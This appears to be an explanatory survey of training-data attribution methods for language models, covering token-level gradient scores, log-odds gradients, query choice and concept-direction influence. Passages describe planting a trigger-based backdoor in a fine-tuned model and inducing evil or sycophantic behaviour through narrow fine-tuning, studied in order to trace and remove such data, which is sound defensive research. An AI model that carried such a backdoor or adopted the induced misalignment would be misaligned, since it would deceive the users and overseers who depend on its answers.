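Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit biases from the method that produces the first ranking. If the top k documents in that ranking have the right format but the wrong content, the procedure will treat them as positives and may increase the weight of the layers that ranked them highly.

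## How averaging over tokens hides the relevant passage

Curvature corrections and learned layer weights change how much each gradient direction or layer counts, but not how much each part of a document counts. If a long page about Marie Curie gives her birthplace in one sentence, that sentence's tokens enter the page's gradient along with hundreds of others, and the score compares only the total with the query.

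### Splitting a score into tokens

The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of outer products, one per token, so most gradient scores also split into token scores. Write gₜ for token t's contribution to the gradient of document d, and H for the curvature matrix. Then

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σₜ gₜ = Σₜ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

Grosse and colleagues used this formula to colour the influential parts of a training passage. For a query about the first President of the United States, the colour often fell on the word before "George", because the model predicts "George" at the previous token, and the update that makes it more likely happens there.

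A token score does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because the activation at a token depends on everything before it and the output gradient depends on the predictions that follow. If a model gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get the high score. Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative scores. They tried defining a token's influence as the effect of erasing it, either from the loss or from the input, but mostly used the simpler sum.

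Different definitions of a token's score produce different maps. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares its token scores with those of EK-FAC and attributes the differences mainly to the two methods' definitions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a training token by how much its log-probability differs between updated versions of the model. In one factual example, the highlighted text included "centered on the city of Rome". Such maps help a reader find the passage behind a high score.

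### What a sum or an average keeps

Suppose the page about Curie has 240 tokens. The token that predicts "Warsaw" contributes 6 to the score, and each of the other 239 contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The total of these random contributions has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √239, or about 7.7, which is larger than the 6 from the "Warsaw" token. A page of the same length that never mentions her birthplace would outrank this one about 29% of the time.

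Dividing every score by 240 doesn't change this ranking, but averaging only each page's ten highest token scores would change it a lot. The page with the fact would score about 1.6 and the others about 1.1, with chance variation of less than 0.1.

The other tokens in a real text share a subject, so their gradients are not independent noise. Xia and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each token's gradient consists of a part common to the whole text, which the topic might determine, and independent noise. As the text gets longer, the noise averages out and the mean approaches the common part. On this model, the common part keeps its full size in the average gradient of a 240-token page, while anything that only one token contributes shrinks to 1/240 of its size. Averaging would then favour topical resemblance over a specific fact, even with no compression and an exact curvature matrix.

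Xia and colleagues proposed the model to explain why longer completions have smaller gradients. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) similarly reports that the average gradient shrinks roughly as 1/log T for a text of T tokens, and suggests that longer texts contain a larger share of unimportant tokens.

Dividing a document's summed gradient by its token count also favours short documents. When Xia and colleagues selected fine-tuning data without scaling gradients to unit norm, they got much shorter examples and a worse model. Scaling to unit norm cancels the division, because the summed and averaged gradients point in the same direction. But it rescales the whole document's gradient at once, so it can't give one relevant sentence more weight relative to the text around it.

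### Why cross-entropy mutes well-learned tokens

The loss itself also weights the tokens. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Their derivatives with respect to p are

- cross-entropy: −1/p
- negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

The first is (1 − p) times the second. By the chain rule, the same holds for the gradient with respect to every parameter:

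∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) ∇(negative log-odds)

The two gradients of a token point in the same direction and differ only in length. At p = 0.5 the cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the other, and at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth as long.

Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 in the statement of Curie's birthplace. With log-odds gradients, this token would contribute 5 to the score, and an irrelevant word elsewhere with a probability of 0.3 would contribute 0.2. With cross-entropy gradients, the contributions become 0.05 and 0.14, so the irrelevant word contributes nearly three times as much as "Warsaw".

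This weighting is correct for the next training step, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from "Warsaw" here. But the model learned this token in earlier steps, when p was lower, and the final model's cross-entropy gradient gives the document little credit for those steps. Log-odds gradients remove this discount but no longer describe a change in the training loss, so the case for using them has to rest on experiments.

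TRAK uses log-odds gradients and multiplies each document's score by 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average probability of the document's tokens. This makes the document's overall score roughly comparable to a cross-entropy score, but it doesn't give the tokens the relative weights they would have under cross-entropy. Chang and colleagues found that applying the factor once per document instead of once per token cut the mean reciprocal rank in their fact search from 0.122 to 0.001.

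With the factor applied to each token and TrackStar's other corrections in place, log-odds gradients scored 0.293 and cross-entropy gradients scored 0.295. A near-tie is expected, because multiplying each log-odds gradient by its own 1 − p gives the cross-entropy gradient. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of dropping the factor altogether.

### A benchmark of invented facts

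Yu, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark uses invented facts, so a model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of fact.

Each function binding is a function that always returns the same value. For instance, f7 returns v7 for every integer, and both names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, in forms such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or an annotated test file. A query reads "The output of f7(67) is", a phrasing the documents never use.

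Some versions add one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(23) is v7", that copies the query's format and ends in the same answer but is about a different function.

The routing rules send everyday objects to a "Cedar" or "Birch" queue according to one of four properties. For luggage, the deciding property is a red strap. Each document contains the rule and eight worked cases. The queries cover combinations of properties that aren't in the documents and use new nouns, such as "valise" for a suitcase.

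The main experiments used 50 facts and from 1 to 50 documents per fact, with three models for most configurations. The measure is Recall@N, the share of the N documents teaching a fact that a method ranks in its top N. If ten documents teach a fact and a method ranks four of them in its top ten, Recall@10 is 0.4. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

The models mostly learned the facts. Without distractors, they answered 89% of function queries correctly after one document per fact and all of them after five or more. With distractors, accuracy ranged from 78% to 99%. Accuracy on the routing rules rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50. With one document per rule, the models scored near chance, so the routing tests start at three.

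Yu and colleagues first ran the methods with their usual scores:

| Method | Functions, N = 1 | Functions, N = 50 | With distractors, average | Routing rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TRAK, 4,000 values | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 values | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

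Much of the sharp drop in TRAK's recall as documents multiply comes from compression. With a projection about 32 times as wide, recall was 0.51 instead of 0.07. The number of documents to tell apart also grew, from 50 at N = 1 to 2,500 at N = 50. Because every model trained for about 1,000 steps, it trained on each document 200 times at N = 1 but only four times at N = 50. The decline therefore can't be attributed to repetition of the facts alone.

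When distractors are present, TRAK fails because of its document weight, 1 − p̄. The models predicted the fact documents so well that their weight was below 0.01, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. Multiplying by this weight favored the distractors by a factor of about twenty and put one of them first for every query.

### Which change repairs the score

Yu and colleagues made two changes: they computed the documents' gradients from log-odds and scored each document by the mean of its ten highest token scores. In one function-binding model with distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten token scores raised recall to 0.30, using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all three tests, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

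The averages over different numbers of documents also include scores that add up all the tokens without dividing by their number:

| Test | Method | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, sum | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, mean | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
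| With distractors | Dot product | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | Dot product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution, in which irrelevant tokens obscure the evidence in a few relevant ones. Their averages suggest that dilution is only part of the explanation. Without distractors, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds gradients raised the dot product from 0.07 to 0.99, even though every token was still in the average. The main obstacle in that case was that cross-entropy had given the well-learned tokens small gradients.

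When distractors were included, dividing by length caused most of the remaining error. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 250, so taking the mean favours the distractor by a factor of about twenty. Under log-odds, replacing the mean with a sum raised the dot product from 0.05 to 0.85, and dropping the irrelevant tokens raised it to 0.99.

TrackStar recovered from 0.14 to 0.96 without distractors, but reached only 0.13 with them. Yu and colleagues suspect, but did not check, that scaling to unit length gives short documents a large weight. Their version of TrackStar also omitted the curvature estimate computed from the queries, so the full method might have handled text that mimics the question template better.

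### Whether the gradient held the specific information

The repaired scores use the same model, queries and documents as the failed ones. Using log-odds only rescales each token's gradient, and selecting tokens only leaves some out. Since recall is perfect, the tokens' gradients must already have contained enough information to identify the fact documents.

A stored document gradient may lack the same information, because a method can't rescale the token gradients separately once it has summed them with cross-entropy weights. Methods that store one compressed gradient per document can switch to log-odds without using more space, but they have to do so before summing. Selecting the top tokens also requires separate token scores for each query, which took about 2.5 times as much computation overall for the group of methods that includes LoGra and TrackStar.

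It is less certain what kind of information this was. When Yu and colleagues used log-odds on the function documents without distractors, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring positions as in the document overall. With cross-entropy, it was 0.2 to 1.3 times as common. But v7 occurs only in documents about f7, so a score that merely matched the answer token would also achieve perfect recall.

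The distractors make this shortcut harder to use but may not rule it out. Each contains v7 once, whereas a fact document repeats it in examples, tables or code. A mean over the ten highest token scores could favour the fact documents because they contain more copies of the answer. Distractors that repeated v7 as often as the fact documents would better test whether the gradients link the value to the right function.

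The shortcut doesn't work for the routing rules, because the documents for every rule contain both "Cedar" and "Birch". The repairs helped much less there. In one example, log-odds moved a relevant document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12, as the highest token scores shifted from the names of items to the words for the two queues. But on average, EK-FAC reached only 0.55 and the dot product 0.31. Both are far above chance, so the gradients probably contain some information about individual rules. However, the documents also share property words with the queries, and BM25 found every document from those words alone.

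### Retraining without the top-ranked documents

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but those documents may not be the ones that influence the model's answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing dataset made from Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples, each a sentence with a gap to fill. They then picked 50 facts the model had learned in fine-tuning.

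Each method chose 11,522 examples to remove, as many as the dataset marks as stating any of the 50 facts. Yu and colleagues retrained the model on the rest with eight random seeds (three for BM25 and for the marked examples) and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on everything, which averaged 86%. The drops are in percentage points:

| Examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Share of marked examples removed | Drop on other facts of the same relations |
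|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Dot product, as published | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Dot product, log-odds and top ten | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All marked examples | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

This is the best evidence that log-odds gradients bring the scores closer to influence, and not just to a matching answer token. The number of removed examples was the same in every row, yet the effect of removing the examples TRAK selected grew fivefold. With only 2,000 removals, the effect grew much less, from 9 points to 13.

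Selecting tokens made little difference in this test. With log-odds gradients, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. This is unsurprising because the training loss covers only the missing words of a short sentence, which leaves few irrelevant predictions to average over.

Some of the larger drop comes from examples that teach a general pattern, such as what kind of answer a birthplace question requires. Accuracy also fell on other facts of the same relations, but it changed by at most 4 points on facts of other relations. Subtracting the same-relation drop gives a rough estimate of the drop specific to the tested facts. Using log-odds raised this estimate from about 4 points to 28 for TRAK. The two changes together raised it from 19 to 32 for EK-FAC and from 4 to 15 for the dot product.

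Removing every example marked as stating one of the facts caused a drop of only 9 points, about a fifth of the drop from removing the examples EK-FAC selected. A method with perfect recall would have chosen exactly those marked examples and done badly on this test. High recall on the invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the most influential documents in natural text.

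### How far the repair might carry over

The benchmark's models had memorised their documents unusually well. With distractors, the average probability of a token in a fact document was above 0.99, so cross-entropy shrank the gradients of most tokens more than a hundredfold. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues pretrained had an average loss of 1.77 on held-out text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.17, where cross-entropy shrinks the gradient by only 17%. Log-odds might therefore help much less with ordinary pretraining text, although the model could still predict a fact as widely repeated as Curie's birthplace with near certainty.

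Fine-tuning also damaged the models' general ability. Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but the three fine-tuned versions that Yu and colleagues checked scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. The researchers did not test the repairs on pretraining data.

Choosing how many tokens to keep is also difficult. Keeping a few worked well for the function bindings, but the routing rules needed more, and keeping too many brought the irrelevant tokens back. Yu and colleagues could see this because they knew which documents were the right ones, but someone tracing a real model's output would have to choose the number without that check. The benchmark also doesn't show that gradients can find what a keyword search misses, because its unusual names and property words make BM25, a keyword search method, nearly perfect.

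Every query in the benchmark also has a one-token answer. The factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token, multiplies every document's score equally, so the choice of loss for the query can't affect the ranking. With a longer answer, cross-entropy would give less weight to the tokens the model predicts confidently and more to the surprising ones, which could change the ranking.

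## How the choice of query decides what is attributed

A query's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient reflects everything in the text, including subject, style and format. Suppose the model answers the Curie question with "Sure, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.2 and "Warsaw" 0.9. "Sure" then adds 1.61 to the loss, while "Warsaw" adds only 0.11. Training on a recipe that begins with "Sure" could therefore lower the query's loss more than training on a statement of Curie's birthplace.

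As with the quiz about rivers, the recipe's high score would be correct but would mislead someone who wanted to know why the model chose Warsaw. The problem is worse for a trait such as flattery or a willingness to give harmful advice, because many different texts can show the trait and each also has its own subject and style.

### Three choices behind every score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence by three choices:

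- the behaviour, which is the number measured on the query, such as its loss;
- the intervention, which is the change to the training data, such as removing an example;
- the training process that turns this change into a new model, such as one more step or full retraining.

If B is the behaviour, θ the trained model and θ′ the model after the intervention and the training process, the influence on query q is

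E[B(q, θ′) − B(q, θ)]

where E averages over chance variation in training. The methods in the earlier sections make different choices:

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Query loss | Extra weight on the example | One step |
| TracIn | Query loss | Extra weight on the example | Steps at several checkpoints, added up |
| Influence function | Query loss | A tiny extra weight | Re-optimisation near the trained model |
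| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour | Removal | Retraining |

Two methods can therefore disagree and both be right, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch. They reserve "approximation error" for a method's failure to estimate its target quantity accurately. A better curvature matrix can reduce approximation error, but it can't correct for choosing the wrong query loss.

They demonstrated the difference on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a logistic regression as the classifier. The model is simple enough to calculate most of the changed models directly. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples under different choices and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

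| Choice that differs | Rankings compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 |

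A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. The hard margin subtracts the highest logit of any other class from the correct class's logit. The soft margin accounts for all the other classes and always rises when the loss falls, so it must produce the same ranking as the loss.

The logit alone disagrees with the loss because it leaves out the logits of the other tokens. A training example that raised the logit of "Warsaw" by 1 and that of "Paris" by 2 would look helpful judged by the "Warsaw" logit, but it would make "Warsaw" less likely relative to "Paris".

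The last row compares the quantities that a gradient dot product and an influence function estimate. Their rankings were almost unrelated, and a small image network gave a similar value of 0.058. Much of the disagreement between these two kinds of method may therefore come from estimating different quantities rather than from careless computation.

### Planted errors in a language model

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 science questions. Each training response contained an explanation followed by the letter of the answer. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. In one example, the explanation correctly says that a car key is about 2 inches long, but the answer given is the letter for 2 feet.

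They measured four behaviours: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation, the logit of the answer, and the answer margin, which compares the answer with its strongest rival. For each behaviour, four gradient methods ranked the training examples. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the planted errors of one kind come first. A random ranking scores about 0.1, because each kind makes up a tenth of the data.

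The best query depended on the kind of error. In finding wrong answers, the answer logit and margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the explanation loss scored between 0.11 and 0.13. In finding wrong explanations, the gradient dot product scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The whole-response loss was better at finding wrong explanations than wrong answers, probably because the answer is only one token among many.

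A second experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Training examples had wrong answers if their prompts contained both the words "Review Set" and a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. Another 500 examples served as distractors. They contained the same kind of note but the words "Practice Set", and kept their correct answers. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of test prompts that met both conditions.

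The scores for TracIn show how much the query matters. All the prompts below contain "Review Set":

| Calibration note in the prompt? | Answer in the query | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Planted wrong answer | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Yes | Correct answer | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| No | Planted wrong answer | 0.301 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.309 |
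| No | Correct answer | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.165 | 0.061 |

A query found most of the harmful examples only when it showed the backdoor in action and the behaviour focused on the answer. When a triggered query contained the correct answer, scores fell below chance. This makes sense because the harmful examples make the correct answer less likely and so rank at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also removed the top 500 examples and retrained. When the query was the answer logit, removing TracIn's selection cut the rate of planted answers from 81% to 5%, the same as removing all 500 harmful examples. When the query was the response loss, the rate was still 56% on average and varied widely between runs.

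Ranking training examples by the similarity of the model's internal states gave a score of 0.492, but 21% of the top 500 were harmless examples containing the trigger, twice the share expected by chance. With TracIn on the answer logit, 0.1% of the top 500 were harmless examples of this kind. The comparison separates resemblance from influence unusually clearly because these examples contain the trigger but don't teach the misbehaviour.

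Even with the answer logit as the query, the other gradient methods did poorly. The plain dot product, TRAK and LESS scored only 0.18 to 0.22, and removing the training examples they selected left the backdoor almost intact. TracIn's advantage was also smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.464 and internal-state similarity scored 0.626.

No behaviour was best for every method either. In a search for mislabelled images, TracIn did better with the logit than with the loss (0.602 against 0.349), but an influence-function method did better with the loss (0.535 against 0.421). As with the number of tokens to keep, the right behaviour is hard to choose without planted examples to check against.

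### Subtracting a wrong answer

The answer margin compares one answer with a rival. A contrastive query does the same for whole texts. It pairs the query q⁺ with a text q⁻ that has the same prompt but a minimally different wrong answer, and subtracts one influence score from the other:

Δ(z) = I(z, q⁺) − I(z, q⁻) = (∇L(q⁺) − ∇L(q⁻))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The second form follows because the influence score is linear in the query gradient. Since the loss is the negative log-probability, L(q⁺) − L(q⁻) equals −m, where

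m = log p(q⁺) − log p(q⁻)

is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The contrastive score is thus an ordinary influence score with −m as the query loss. A positive score means that the training example widened the lead. The method needs no second pass through the training data, because the subtraction takes place in the query gradient.

Suppose we contrast "Warsaw" with "Paris" for the Curie question, written without option letters. Every page about Curie gains 5 in both terms from the shared topic, and a quiz in a similar layout gains 8 in both from the shared format:

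| Document | Influence on "Warsaw" | Influence on "Paris" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of her birthplace | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Biography | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | −4 |
| Page about her marriage | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 |
| Quiz about rivers | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 |

The ordinary score ranks the quiz first, while the contrastive score ranks the statement first. The contrastive score also gives the quiz and the marriage page a score of zero, and shows that the biography favoured the wrong city.

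Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, proposed a contrastive score for tracing errors in generated text. It subtracts a training example's influence on a human-corrected text from its influence on the model's faulty one. Subtraction adds little in a task with two possible labels, because making one less likely always makes the other more likely. It is more useful for a language model, which has so many possible outputs that an example can make the faulty text more likely without making the corrected one less likely.

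"Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models" tested its contrastive method by planting false names in training summaries of news articles, such as "China" where the article was about England. TracIn found these errors less reliably than keyword search did, while the contrastive method found them with a mean average precision of 0.93. On real news summaries, removing the examples this method picked and retraining reduced invented names by 70%, compared with 20% for the best alternative.

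Those results don't isolate the effect of the contrast, because Ladhak and colleagues also replaced the gradient dot product with actual changes in loss after a few training steps and trained a classifier on the resulting scores.

### When the shared part does not cancel

The contrast also keeps any unintended difference between the two answers. Go back to the multiple-choice version, in which the model gave "B" a probability of 0.4, "C" 0.1 and "The" 0.5. In the last layer, the prediction errors for the three tokens are

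- (−0.6, 0.1, 0.5) if the answer is "B";
- (0.4, −0.9, 0.5) if the answer is "C".

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (−1, 1, 0). The entry for "The" cancels, which removes the effect of quizzes' shared tendency to move probability away from "The". But the scores still depend on which letter is the correct answer. The quiz question about rivers, whose answer is "C", had errors of (0.1, −0.6, 0.5) and an activation similarity of 10, so it now contributes −7. A similar question whose answer was "B", with errors of (−0.6, 0.1, 0.5), would contribute +7, whatever its subject. Shuffling the options and averaging the scores should remove most of this effect.

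Answers written out as words have a similar problem. A Warsaw bus timetable might have an influence of 4 on "Warsaw" and 0 on "Paris". Its contrastive score of 4 would be higher than the statement's 3, although the timetable doesn't mention Curie. The more often an answer word occurs in the corpus, the more documents can affect the score for unrelated reasons. Keyword search is an extreme case because a BM25 contrast between a fact and its false counterpart depends only on the two answer words, as Sindlinger and colleagues note.

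The wording and length of the answers also matter. If the wrong answer were "in the French capital, Paris", its extra tokens would give Curie pages more chances to match. The topic might then add 5 to the first term and 8 to the second, so the page about her marriage would score −3.

Scaling query gradients to unit length before subtracting them can keep their shared topic from cancelling. If the gradients are (4, 3) for the right answer and (4, 0) for the wrong one, where the first entry is the topic, their difference is (0, 3) and the topic cancels. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and their difference is (−0.2, 0.6), so a purely topical document would get a negative score. Subtracting first and scaling afterwards avoids this.

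A contrast over many pairs also needs a rule for weighting them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones using the loss −log σ(m), where m is the grammatical sentence's lead and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient of this loss is −σ(−m)∇m, so a pair with no lead gets a weight of 0.5 and a pair with a lead of 3 gets about 0.05. The query therefore gives more weight to distinctions the model makes weakly.

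### Contrasts for a trait

A trait such as harmfulness has no single wrong word that can be swapped in a query. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, built a contrast from ten sampled answers to each question. They had another language model score how well-behaved each answer was, and subtracted the question's average score from each score. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its centred score.

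Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 9. Subtracting the average, 4, gives weights of −3, −2 and 5. If a training example gains 5 from each answer because they all give advice in English, the weighted gains add up to −15 − 10 + 25 = 0. Any feature common to all the answers cancels because the weights sum to zero. A subject or tone that occurs mainly in the badly behaved answers does not cancel.

### Replacing the loss with an internal direction

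Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, stop using the probability of any answer as the behaviour. They measure how strongly a trait registers inside the model, in four steps:

1. Choose a direction v in the activations of one layer to represent the trait. It can come from a linear probe, which separates texts with the trait from texts without it, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features.
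2. Run a test text x through the model and compute f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the model's parameters.
4. Use this gradient in the influence function in place of the query-loss gradient.

With a sign that makes trait-strengthening examples positive, the score is

−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1), f is 2.0. A training example that moved the activation to (2, 1.5) would raise f to 2.4, so the method should give that example a positive score.

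The new behaviour removes only one of the ways that resemblance can raise a score. The direction v changes the output-gradient factor in the token-pair formula, because the query's output gradients no longer come from errors in predicting words. But the activation factor stays the same, so a training text with a similar subject or layout can still score higher.

### Filtering data by concept

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They used a language model to score how evil or sycophantic the fine-tuned models were, from 0 to 100. They then used the highest-scoring responses as the test texts for attribution.

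The rankings were tested by removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples and retraining. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models less evil, and Concept Influence separated the two ends of the ranking better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. For sycophancy in Qwen, a method that uses the same kind of direction but needs less compute was best on opinions and medical advice. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions differed only in the query, yet their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

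Training on just the top 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* gives an evil score of roughly 1% with all the data and around 10% with the selected examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the full dataset is harmless, so any method that merely recognised the bad half would have an advantage. A random selection from the bad half would be a fairer comparison.

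### Cheaper versions

Kowal and colleagues also derive two much faster scores from Concept Influence. They first replace the curvature matrix with the identity. The chain rule then gives

−vᵀ M ∇ₐL(z)

where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's activation, and M describes how a parameter change prompted by the training text affects the activation for the test text. Replacing M with the identity leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which no longer depends on the test text.

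The negative gradient points towards activations that would make the training answer more likely. Projection Difference approximates it by the difference between the activation for the training answer y and that for the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt:

v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

This is another contrast, because what the two answers share, including the subject of the prompt, tends to cancel. Vector Filter drops the model's own answer and keeps only v · a(x, y).

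For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 and Vector Filter took 57. The Concept Influence time excludes computing the inverse curvature matrix.

Vector Filter measures how strongly a text expresses the trait, not what the model would learn from it. A text could score highly even if the model already writes that way and would hardly change from training on it. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts do not account for the effect of removing an example.

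The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test conversations, as with extreme opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely and Projection Difference became less reliable. Both methods rely on the trait being visible in the training data, and a wrong sum contains little that looks evil.

Vector Filter nevertheless gave the best result on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations with some toxic content. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of only 0.8. Recognising toxic text may be enough for cleaning such a dataset, even if it is little help in measuring influence.

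### Whether a concept direction is only a topic

A direction fitted to evil texts may partly encode their usual topics, such as crime or war. Ranking training examples by that direction would then favor those that resemble a broader topic rather than those that resemble a single query.

Kowal and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of query affects what is attributed. They asked a fine-tuned model a question about revenge, and it recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They then grouped the training examples by sparse-autoencoder features and added up each group's influence. Ordinary influence functions gave more weight to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence gave more weight to groups about slavery and race, conspiracy theories and crime, and almost all of these groups' influence came from the misaligned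 half of the data.

The second list is closer to the trait, but slavery and crime are also topics. Both halves of the dataset contain answers to politically sensitive survey questions, which controls for the subject of the question but not for the topics raised in the answers. The top group's score was nearly 2,000 times that of the top group for ordinary influence functions, but the ratio means little because one method measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

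The mathematics dataset is better evidence against the objection. Both halves consist of school word problems, so they hardly differ in topic, yet filtering with Concept Influence changed the evil score more than filtering with the other methods did. The gradient therefore seems to add information that the direction alone lacks. A further test could compare a neutral article about crime with malicious advice about gardening.

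Ranking documents by how strongly they activate a direction, without using gradients, can select documents that do not reliably cause the behaviour the direction controls. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found sparse-autoencoder features that control misbehaviour. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made up to 62% of the model's answers misaligned. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents included stories of villains and domination, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably make models misaligned.

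Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did have that effect. So a direction can control a trait and still retrieve documents that only share the trait's subject. The form of the training text also mattered, either because it was structured as questions and answers or because a model had written it.

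## Testing whether attribution finds the documents that state a fact

Fact tracing tests an attribution method on facts the model can state, such as Marie Curie's birthplace. Researchers mark the training documents that state the same fact and measure how high the method ranks them. They can identify these documents in advance by checking what each one says, which they can't do for the documents that made a model sycophantic. The test requires no retraining, so it can cover thousands of facts, even in models that are too expensive to train twice.

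Suppose three documents are marked as stating that Curie was born in Warsaw, and a method ranks them 2nd, 5th and 40th. Recall@10 is the share of the marked documents in the top ten, here 2/3. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first marked document, here 1/2. If the first marked document for a second fact ranks 10th, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for the two facts is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. MRR depends only on how early a method finds one document that states each fact. Some researchers, including Chang and colleagues, define recall@10 as the share of facts with at least one marked document in the top ten, and by that definition the Curie fact would score 1.

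### The first benchmark

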